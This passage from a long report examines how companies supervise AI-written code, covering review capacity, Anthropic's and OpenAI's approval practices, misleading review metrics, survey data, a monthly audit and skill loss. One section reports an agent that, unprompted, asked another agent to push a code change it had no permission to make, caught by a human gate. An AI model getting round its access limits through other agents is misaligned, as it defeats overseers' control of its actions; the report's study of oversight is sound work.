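The last row uses three more invented figures. A 15-minute review catches 20% of serious faults, an hour's review catches 60%, and the riskiest tenth of changes contains 70% of the serious faults. On these assumptions, reviewing only the riskiest tenth for an hour each catches twice as many serious faults as reviewing every change for 15 minutes, in less than half the time. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth for 15 minutes each saves even more time but catches fewer faults than reviewing every change.

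The result depends heavily on how well the company identifies risky changes. Hour-long reviews of the tenth it judges riskiest will catch as many serious faults as 15-minute reviews of every change only if that tenth contains at least a third of those faults. A tenth chosen at random would contain about a tenth of the faults, and reviewing it for an hour per change would catch only 6% of the total.

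Authors in a hurry shouldn't make this choice, for the same reason they shouldn't set the level of stakes for their own work. An automatic rule can send any change to payments, login, permissions or database structure to a senior engineer. Senior engineers can also review a few of the other 108 changes each day to find out what the rule misses.

Approvers are inconsistent even when they have enough time. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI decisions a broken model for this reason. As with permission prompts, this inconsistency is a reason to require fewer approvals, but not to eliminate them.

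### What "final approval" means at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a version of this selective approach. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, explains that Claude writes most of the code, but engineers direct the work, set its intent and own "final approval". More than half of all code goes in through an internal version of Claude Tag, a Claude agent that works in the company's chat channels.

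Anthropic sorts its codebase by risk to decide which changes need human approval. It reserves human review for code that is regulated or truly critical, and some entire codebases have strict human approval. For the rest, several AI reviewers, each with a narrow job, examine a pull request and can approve it automatically. The system logs each automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

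Owning final approval therefore means two things. For critical code, a person approves each change before it goes in. For other code, people decide which changes AI may approve and later check some of its decisions. These later checks can show that an AI reviewer has started missing problems, but they can't keep the bad changes they find from reaching users. Clinton doesn't say how much of the code is critical or what share of the AI's decisions people check, so outsiders can't tell how often a person makes the decision. He also doesn't say who authorizes a deployment.

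AI reviewers at Anthropic are tested before they get this authority. A new one starts in "shadow mode", in which it posts comments for a person to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves the rest for people or other safeguards to catch.

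One incident shows why a human gate can still matter. Anthropic has an agent that investigates alerts and can read production logs, write documents and post messages, but can't change code. After a model upgrade, and without being told to, it asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. The second agent could write code, so the first had found a way around its own limits. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that an agent's access includes whatever it can get other agents to do.

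Anthropic's advice to customers is stricter than its own practice. Its playbook doesn't let AI findings count as approval of a pull request, and requires a person responsible for that part of the code to approve each one. Anthropic may be more cautious on behalf of companies that have less experience with AI reviewers.

Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer service software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%. This suggests that a service can become more reliable with some automatic approval, but it doesn't show that automatic approval caused the improvement.

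### What replaces approval at OpenAI

One team at OpenAI has gone further by making human review of pull requests optional, and its agents often merge their own. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the product these agents built from an empty folder in five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests.

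Several things replace the human decision:

- **Agent reviews.** Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for specific reviews, and keeps revising until all of them are satisfied.
- **Trying the product.** The agent starts a separate copy of the app for each change and operates it through a browser. For a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the repaired version.
- **Fixed rules.** Automated checks reject code that breaks the product's architecture, for example by connecting parts that should stay separate.
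- **Continuous repair.** Background agents look for code that departs from the team's principles and propose corrections. Before that, engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop".

People still set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcomes. The agent is supposed to call on a person when a decision needs judgment.

The size of the team's pull requests did as much as their number to make human review impractical. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, hardly more than the engineers in the capacity example, and an engineer could have reviewed that many in under an hour at 15 minutes each. But the 1,500 pull requests contained a million lines, an average of almost 670 each, far too many to read properly in 15 minutes.

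Lopopolo defends having few mandatory checks on the grounds that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is sensible for the product in question, a test version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside. If a button breaks, a colleague reports it and an agent fixes it. The policy is poorly suited to a payment system or a customer database, where repaying customers is expensive even if the code is easy to fix.

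Lopopolo gives no figures for failures, and he warns against assuming that the approach works elsewhere without similar investment. He also doesn't know how coherent a codebase written entirely by agents will remain over several years.

StrongDM's ban on human code review is a harder case because the company makes security software. McCarthy recommends that teams like his spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. At that price, replacing human approval might not save money. For the eight seniors in the example, 3.75 hours of review a day could well cost less than the $40,000 a day that 40 engineers would spend on AI, though the AI would also write and test the code.

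### Who answers for a fault nobody could have found

In July 2026, Microsoft released a fix for the servers that sit in front of Microsoft 365. The fix had a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it was in production worldwide for more than three months before the company's November outage (Woodruff, 2026, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, citing Microsoft's initial report). Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Even if whoever approved the fix had read every line and watched a flawless gradual release, they probably wouldn't have found the bug without a test that produced that kind of load.

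Blaming such an approver would be unfair, and it wouldn't prevent the next outage. The same is true of a senior engineer whose quota allows 15 minutes per change, if the fault takes an hour to find. The managers who set the quota determined how likely the engineer was to catch the fault. If the approver takes all the blame, those managers have no reason to change the quota.

Approvers who can't get into trouble for a bad approval may stop reading what they approve, so they should be held responsible for doing the checks they agreed to do, but not for every result. An approver who agreed to check whether a rollback existed and didn't should answer for that, even if the release went well. If an approver made every agreed check and missed a hidden fault, they should not be held responsible for it. Whoever designed the process should then explain why no check covered that kind of fault, and whether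 one should.

Like code reviewers, approvers need managers who accept refusals and don't just count completed changes. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's engineers published in October, Terkowitz (2026) called counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could do harm. Terkowitz favors long-term outcomes instead, but concedes that they are slow to appear and hard to measure.

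None of this reduces what a company owes its customers. A customer whom a shop has overcharged shouldn't have to find out whether a person or an agent approved the change. The law is less clear about who has to pay. Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if agent-written security software failed because of an error that no human saw. The liable parties might include the engineers who designed the process, the provider of the AI model and the company that sold the product.

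Customers would have trouble judging the risk beforehand. A vendor could truthfully tell them that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it until it passed a threshold. But no industry standard defines what threshold is good enough, and the contract probably contains the same disclaimers as one for software that people reviewed. A Stanford Law School article suggests that a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its test results. No vendor had done so when the article appeared, partly because insurers have no category for software that nobody reviewed. Delinea, a security company, has since bought StrongDM, so an owner that didn't design the process may now have to answer these questions.

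A written record makes it easier to assign responsibility fairly. For the installment repair, the approver could write: "I checked the test results for this version and tried the rollback. I did not read the code. The payments team will compare every installment plan with its order total for the first week." If a customer later finds a plan that is off by a cent, the company can see which check failed or was missing, and who had agreed to do it.

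## Measuring whether supervision actually happens

An approver's note can show what one person checked before one release. A company that merges thousands of changes a month needs something quicker to read, so it uses metrics such as the share of changes that a person approved. Most of these metrics record only that someone clicked a button or typed a comment, which people can do without checking the code.

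A company needs to know what share of serious faults its people stop. That share depends on the proportion of changes they check and on d in the cost rule, the chance that a check catches a fault. If every change is equally likely to contain a serious fault, a team that checks 90% of changes and catches a tenth of the faults in them stops 9% of all faults. A team that checks only 30% but catches half stops 15%, even though it appears to supervise far less.

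### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | Supervision looks better than it is if | Supervision looks worse than it is if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes with any human review | People approve without reading | Someone reads a change and leaves no trace |
| Share with substantive review (at least one written comment) | The comment is "thanks" | A careful reader finds nothing to criticize |
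| Share with silent approval (no comment) | Reviewers learn to add a token comment, which lowers the share | Most changes are small and correct |
| Time spent | The change sat in a queue | The reviewer had already worked through the design with the author |
| Approval rate | Reviewers reject many changes for reasons unrelated to faults, such as duplication | Nearly all the work is good |
| Share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch | The faults are obvious, or reviewers know when to expect them | The faults are harder to find than real ones |

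Comments are a poor way to judge one reviewer or one change. Suppose one reviewer of the installment repair asks for a clearer variable name, misses the extra cent and approves. Another spends forty minutes on the corrected version, tries several totals by hand, finds nothing wrong and approves without comment. The first review would count as substantive and the second as a silent approval. Comments are more useful across thousands of changes, because careful readers will usually find something to say about some of them. If comments become much rarer, either the code has improved a lot or people are reading less of it.

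Bots can inflate review counts. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, they made about 38% of the review entries and about half of the comments. A dashboard that counted all these entries and comments as reviews would have shown far more supervision than people provided. Anthropic's figure for human involvement in tool calls could also overstate supervision, because involvement could mean a close check or a single typed message.

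Companies usually know how long a pull request stayed open, but few know how long anyone spent reading it. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the number of comments and the time to merge from what was visible when a pull request opened, such as its size and description. These features explained the results only modestly. The researchers suspect that reviewers' availability and each project's habits play a large part, so a long wait is weak evidence of close scrutiny. A very short time is stronger evidence of poor review, because someone who approves 600 changed lines two minutes after first seeing them can't have read them properly.

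Approval rates are the hardest to interpret. As with the 97% for permission prompts, a high rate could mean good work or careless approval.

Planting faults is the only one of the six that measures d directly, because the company knows what reviewers should have found. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is an example. But planted faults take work to prepare, and the result applies only to the kinds of faults someone thought to plant.

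Any of these measures becomes less reliable once managers reward people for scoring well on it. If a company sets a target for substantive reviews, a reviewer can meet it by typing "nice work" before each approval.

### What happened to review when a company doubled its output

The most detailed record of supervision over time comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* analyzes the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

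The number of pull requests the average active developer opened each month doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers adopting AI and using it more. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled.

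The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive human review fell from about 39% to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around 50%.

The shares alone don't show how the counts changed, because the total number of pull requests tripled. The last two columns below give counts by applying the shares to 1,000 earlier pull requests and 3,100 later ones.

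| | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% | 390 | 650 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 50% | 500 | 1,500 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 110 | 990 |
| AI review, with or without a person | 19% | 84% | 190 | 2,600 |

The researchers give most of the shares as approximate, so the rows don't add up exactly. The decline would look steeper if measured from the peak, before the order to double output, when about 48% of merged pull requests received substantive review.

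The table shows that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many as before went through without any human review. A manager could truthfully cite the first figure as an increase in careful review. The second probably matters more to customers, because a fault does the same damage however many other changes someone read that month.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading, rather than to have become lazier, and to haveքuickly approved most of the extra work or never seen it. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each comment had to cover more code.

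Greater trust in AI-written code doesn't explain the decline well either. The company labeled the pull requests it attributed to AI, and the researchers compared these with others the same developer opened that month, adjusting for size. After the order to double output, the labeled pull requests were no less likely than the others to get a human review. The shortage of reviewers' time seems to have affected all code.

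Only about 16% of pull requests had no AI review at the end, so AI must have reviewed at least half of the 990 that no person reviewed. That is better than no review, but Shen and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss many faults.

The company may have used its reviewers' time sensibly if the 990 were corrections to help pages, but it took a serious risk if they included changes to how customers log in. The study doesn't break them down by risk. It reports that, late in the period, the company began letting some pull requests through on AI review and automatic approval, so at least some of the gap was deliberate policy.

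The company also suited AI unusually well, since it had many new codebases and no limits on spending for the tools. Output may have grown less at other companies, which would have put less pressure on reviewers. The general pattern fits the less thorough reviews that developers elsewhere reported to Newman and colleagues.

### How review time improved without faster reviews

The same records show how a measure of time can mislead. The researchers tracked the time within which 90% of merged pull requests went from first saved work to merge. It rose during 2025 to a peak of nearly 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. A manager who saw only this figure would conclude that the company had solved its review problem.

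For pull requests that received a substantive human review, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because more pull requests received no such review.

Pull requests labeled as AI work also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, and people left about 9% more comments on them. This may not reflect extra scrutiny, because they went through no more rounds of revision than other pull requests. The researchers interpret the delay as the bottleneck to expect when code is written faster but not reviewed faster.

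### Why few reversals don't prove that quality held

When a change causes trouble, a team can reverse it with another pull request that restores the old code. These reversals made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reversals should have become more common if weaker review had let through a lot of bad code. However, they say they can't rule out some harm to quality.

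Part of the problem is that the share of changes reversed can fall while the number of reversals rises. Suppose a company reverses 20 of 1,000 changes, or 2%, and later reverses 45 of 3,100, or about 1.5%. The share has fallen, but customers have been through more than twice as many failures. The effect was milder at the company in the study, where the researchers estimate that AI use raised the number of reversals per developer by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8.

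A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no visible trouble for years. If people read less code, they may find fewer faults and reverse fewer changes, so the figure could improve as supervision gets worse.

Teams can also repair a fault without reversing the change that caused it. A developer who learns of the extra cent in the installment code would probably ask an agent to correct it rather than revert the change and bring back the missing cent. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new-feature pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. Their check on fixes that closely followed AI-labeled work was inconclusive.

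No one assigned jobs to AI agents at random. If developers gave agents the safer jobs, AI-labeled code would look better than if it had been written for the same jobs as other code.

Incidents that reached customers would be a more convincing measure if someone traced each one to the change that caused it and recorded who had reviewed that change. The study had no such data, and the company's own target gave nobody a reason to collect it. The target was to double merged pull requests per engineer, and the company met it, but the count would have been the same if nobody had read the pull requests.

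### Review records on GitHub

Public projects allow a broader but shallower look. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a sign of popularity). They sorted them by who had left a recorded review:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
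| AI only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

The first two rows total 28,246 pull requests, or 84%, with no recorded human participation. These shares come from the paper's counts. Its text puts the share of reviewed pull requests in which both people and AI took part at 40%, but the counts give 31%.

The 84% may include changes that a maintainer read and merged without typing anything, because Duma and colleagues' data can't separate silent approvals from no review, so they count both as no review. At the company that doubled its output, 32% of pull requests had no human review at the end. Counting silent approvals as no review would raise that to about 79%, close to the figure for GitHub. Even before the increase, it would have been about 61%.

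Not all recorded human participation is evaluation. Of the comments people left on agents' pull requests, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, and 7% dealt with automated systems. The remaining 65% included detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues tried to separate real feedback from such remarks but gave up because the two overlapped too much.

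In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, people left a recorded review on 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. Many public projects evidently record few reviews whoever writes the code, so it would be wrong to blame the low figures on agents alone. Among reviewed pull requests, however, 8% of agents' and 25% of people's were reviewed only by people. The comparison didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

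The same counts imply that only about 10% of agents' pull requests outside those shared projects had a recorded human review. Some of these projects may have a single maintainer, who starts the agent and merges its work without needing to write to anyone.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a smaller count from 2026, gives a much higher figure. It covers 230 merged agent pull requests from May and early June, in projects that belonged to an organization or had at least 10 stars. A human reviewer appeared on 55.7% of the pull requests. In a sample this size, chance alone could move the figure by about six percentage points, far too little to explain the gap. The projects and period are different, and the count includes only merged work. It may also include reviewers who approved without commenting. Anyone who quotes a review rate should therefore say what counted as a review.

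Rahman and colleagues cite research that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, and 74% of these required human involvement. But if a person can meet the requirement without leaving a record, nobody can later check whether they did. One sentence from the reviewer about what they tested would solve most of this problem with little effort.

### What developers say they do

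Surveys can cover reading that leaves no record, but people may not describe their own habits accurately. Survey questions are also often about something close to supervision rather than supervision itself.

Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its *Developer Survey 2026*, and 14,304 of those respondents answered a question about trust in AI output. The most common answer, at 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions, while 12% didn't trust it for most work. These answers suggest healthy caution, but a developer can sincerely say that they trust only what they can verify and still skip the verification when busy.

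Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked more than 1,100 developers directly about checking AI-generated code. Although 96% didn't fully trust it to work correctly, only 48% said they always check it before committing (saving) it. The match with Stack Overflow's 48% is a coincidence, because that figure measures trust.

Sonar benefits if companies worry about unchecked code, so it had a reason to emphasize the gap. "Always" is also a strict standard, since someone who checks everything except changes to comments would have to say no. But people tend to overstate good habits, so the true share who always check could well be below 48%. An older survey by Cloudsmith, another software vendor, had a similar result. Around a third of its respondents didn't review AI-generated code before deploying it, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*.

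Developers also limit what they use AI for. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of respondents who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This keeps many agents away from the most dangerous work, whether or not anyone checks the code they write.

Stack Overflow also ran a smaller survey in April 2026, with 1,100 respondents according to SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026). The share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% in a year. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) emphasizes that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. That figure includes the 24% who chose an answer combining two claims, that they review most of their agents' work and that they frequently stop the agents before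 they finish. A developer who lets the agent run to the end and then reads every line would have no obvious answer to choose.

These surveys mostly cover different people from the GitHub records, where 84% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human participation. Sonar asked authors whether they check their own work. Those checks happen before a pull request opens and leave no trace in it. The GitHub records mainly show whether anyone commented afterward. Both could be accurate if many authors check their agents' code and few colleagues comment on it.

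Surveys also measure the share of developers who check AI-written code, while records measure the share of changes that were checked. Suppose five developers always check AI-written code and make one change a day each, and five others never check and make four a day each. Half the developers always check, but only 5 of the 25 daily changes are checked. If people who check less also produce more, which seems likely, a survey will overstate the share of code that has been checked.

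Companies' public accounts of their supervision can also be too favorable. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. METR based this suspicion partly on examples withheld from the public version.

### A monthly audit

A company can inspect its own changes instead of relying on surveys or a single coverage figure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* advises companies to set targets for how much code people review and how deeply, to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. It doesn't propose a procedure or sample sizes. The following audit is one possible procedure, with sample sizes based on ordinary statistics. It assumes a company that merges about 3,100 changes a month, about 310 of them serious, such as changes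 to payments or login.

| Check | Monthly sample | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Count changes with a human comment, a silent approval or no human review, separately for each level of stakes | Every merged change | A serious change without human review, or a rise in unreviewed changes that nobody decided on |
| Compare approval time with the size of the change | Every human approval | Large changes approved faster than anyone could read them |
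| Look for changes filed at too low a level | 60 random changes without human review | Any that affects payments, login, permissions or personal data |
| Have a second expert repeat the review | 30 random serious changes with a silent approval | Any serious fault, or an approver who can't explain what the change does |
| Plant faults | 20 serious changes | Reviewers catch fewer than half over three months, or clearly fewer than in the previous three |

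The counts should exclude bots, authors' comments on their own changes, and commands to agents. Reports should give numbers as well as shares, because the share of unread changes can stay the same while the number triples.

If none of the 60 unreviewed changes sampled in a month turns out to be serious, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all its unreviewed changes are serious. If there are 990 unreviewed changes, almost 50 could still be serious. After a year of clean samples, 720 changes in all, the limit falls to about 0.4%. One month's sample can therefore reveal a high rate of serious changes, but ruling out a low rate takes longer.

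The right sample size hardly depends on the size of the company, because sixty random changes are about as informative for 100,000 changes as for 1,000. A team that merges only 100 changes a month can spread the same sample over a quarter. The sample has to be random because people who choose the changes tend to pick tidy ones.

The repeated reviews take the most time, 30 hours a month at an hour each. The second expert shouldn't see the earlier comments or the AI reviewer's verdict, or they will tend to look in the same places. Finding no serious faults in 30 changes means only that the share of changes with one is probably below 10%, so the results become reassuring only after many months. The conversations with approvers are useful sooner. An approver who can explain why the installments must add up to the order total has probably read the code, even if they wrote nothing at the time.

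To plant a fault, someone outside the reviewing team copies a real change, adds the fault and submits it as an ordinary pull request. The faults should resemble ones that have caused incidents at the company, and some should be hard to spot. Before submitting anything, the organizer sets the build system to block these pull requests from merging, and tests that it does, so that a mistaken approval can't harm a customer. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when, and they should be told about the planted fault as soon as they have decided on the pull request.

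Twenty planted faults a month are too few to judge how well reviewers did that month. If reviewers catch 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Catching 30 of 60 over three months narrows this to between 37% and 63%. A fall from 50% to 25% between one quarter and the next would be hard to explain by chance, while a fall to 40% could easily be luck. Planting many more faults would make the test less realistic, because 20 among 310 serious changes is already about one in 16. Real serious faults are probably rarer, so reviewers who expect this many may be more alert than usual.

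Running the company's AI reviewers on the same 20 changes can show whether people catch faults that the AI reviewers miss. If the AI reviewers catch 12 faults and people catch 8, including 5 that the AI reviewers missed, the two together catch 17. If all 8 are among the 12, human review has added nothing for these kinds of faults, and the human reviewers' time may be more useful elsewhere.

The results should be used to assess the review process, not to rank individuals. With 20 faults spread over many reviewers, most will see one or none, so an individual score would be almost entirely luck. Scoring individuals would also encourage them to warn each other about suspected tests. The results should go to someone other than the manager who sets the output target, since that manager has a reason to prefer good news.

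If reviewers catch only one planted fault in five, asking them for more comments is unlikely to help. The company can give each reviewer fewer changes, send payment code to people who know it, or add independent tests for the kinds of faults reviewers missed. Until reviewers catch more of the next quarter's planted faults, the company should treat human approval of high-stakes code as weak evidence and release such changes more slowly.

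## Keeping people able to judge the work

A reviewer may miss a planted fault because they were in a hurry or because they don't know enough to recognize it. Most programmers learned to judge code by writing it, and agents now do much of the writing. In its 2025 staff study, Anthropic used the term "paradox of supervision" for the problem that supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it.

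People can lose general coding skill, such as working out why a loop runs once too often. They can lose track of a codebase and forget, for instance, that refunds and installments share the same rounding code. They can also get out of the habit of doubting plausible results. These losses can occur separately. An experienced engineer who just joined the team has the skill but doesn't know the codebase, and someone with both may still approve a one-cent rounding error because the tests passed.

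Some of Anthropic's interviewees were worried. One said that when you debug a hard problem by hand, you read a lot of code that doesn't help solve it but teaches you how the system works, and that this happens less when Claude goes straight to the problem. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing the work "the hard way". The security engineer who recognized one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way" needed that kind of experience. These are opinions, but they aren't limited to Anthropic. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 of 21 developers named their declining understanding of the codebase as a leading concern.

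### Learning less with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on coding skill. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although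 Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

Scores also varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
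| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But participants chose their own approach, and people who ask questions may be better learners anyway.

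The experiment shows that people learned less in one sitting, but not that experienced programmers lose skills they already have or that the gap lasts. Evidence on longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those linked to elite contest rosters. Elite programmers may use AI differently, or they may be likely to improve under almost any conditions.

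A closer parallel to experts losing a skill comes from medicine. According to a column in Deseret News (2025), gastroenterologists who had used AI during colonoscopies showed a decline in their baseline skills once they no longer had the AI.

### Losing track of your own code

Shen and Tamkin tested people using a chat assistant, and suspected that they would learn even less with an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding with an agent, though they asked about students' own code rather than a new library. In their study, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students then answered surprise questions about their own code.

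| Question about their own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first question, so agent users barely recognized their own code. But they predicted the effect of a change about as well as the others, which suggests they knew what the game did but not how the code was written.

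The students then had to add features without the agent. Agent users did at least as well as chatbot users, but only because they started from more complete code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, agent users did worse.

The agent also hid differences in skill. Among chatbot users, students with stronger backgrounds wrote more accurate code. With the agent, novices' code was as accurate as experts', although the novices understood it less well. A manager who looks only at finished work therefore can't tell who could judge it.

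In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested a task closer to a reviewer's job. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one small program by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then put faults into all three programs and asked participants to find them.

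| Code | Share of faults found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 67% | 4 min 8 s |

Using AI saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to their search for faults. But they missed 20% of the faults in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in code they wrote without it. A company that measured only time would see a large gain and overlook the increase in missed faults.

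Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they spotted 59% of the faults they found in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. Remembering the original helps when someone has altered working code, but not when the mistake was there from the start, as with the extra cent. Authors may therefore be worse at finding an agent's original mistakes than these results suggest.

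Not every experiment has found a loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI, though with 21 participants it could easily have missed a moderate one. They also cite a study of 15 people by Qiao and colleagues, in which GitHub's Copilot improved people's performance on existing code but not their understanding of it. None of these studies exactly replicates Shen and Tamkin's, and the three that found people understood less all used small tasks and models that are now old.

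### Accepting what looks right

Participants in Oertel's experiment did not use the time that AI saved to check its work more. Screen recordings show that they ran the program and its tests about as often with AI as without. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self.

In the web game experiment, agent users who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, and those who let changes through automatically answered 62%. The first group had also scored higher on a skills quiz beforehand (71% against 60%), so the habit probably explains only part of the gap. Both experiments show people checking lightly on a single day. It would take a much longer study to find out whether months of good results make people doubt an agent less.

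### Do experts get better results from agents?

Anthropic studied real work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user appeared to get what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved code.

Anthropic found that novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while people rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28 to 33%. In sessions that hit trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

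The relevant expertise wasn't mainly in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows how payments must add up could count as an expert while using a programming language for the first time. That accountant might well notice a total that is a cent too high, but would probably miss a security hole in the same file.

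The expertise ratings are partly circular, because Claude judged expertise from signs such as who corrected whom, and a session that goes badly can make an expert look like a novice. The study also measures whether users got a result, not whether they could judge it. A session can count as a verified success if the tests pass, even when the user has committed a payments change with a hidden fault.

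### Will people still need these skills?

Some of Anthropic's interviewees weren't worried about their skills fading. One thought this would matter only if programming someday went back to the way it was, and didn't believe it would. Programmers have given up skills before. Most no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, because modern languages do it for them. If agents become as dependable as those languages, checking their code line by line will waste an expert's time.

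AI reviewers aren't that dependable yet. Those tested on Django changes accepted at least 45% of the incorrect ones. But agents have improved quickly, and a company that trains people for ten years of code review may be preparing them for a job that won't exist.

People can also learn from working with agents. One interviewee said that testing ideas faster had accelerated their learning. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a purpose-built AI learning environment learned more in the short term than people with an ordinary AI assistant, by about half a standard deviation. Both groups had AI, so the result shows that the tool's design matters, but not whether people learn more with AI than without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier experiments, in which AI often improved immediate performance while later unaided performance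 was flat or lower, depending on the design. This evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

Both sides could be right, since people may be losing skills that they need less and less. The danger is that the skills disappear before the need does. Two kinds of evidence would help settle whether that is happening:

- With each new model, a company could repeat the audit's comparison of human and AI reviewers on planted faults. If experts find almost nothing that the AI reviewers miss, even in payment and login code, the need for expert checking is shrinking.
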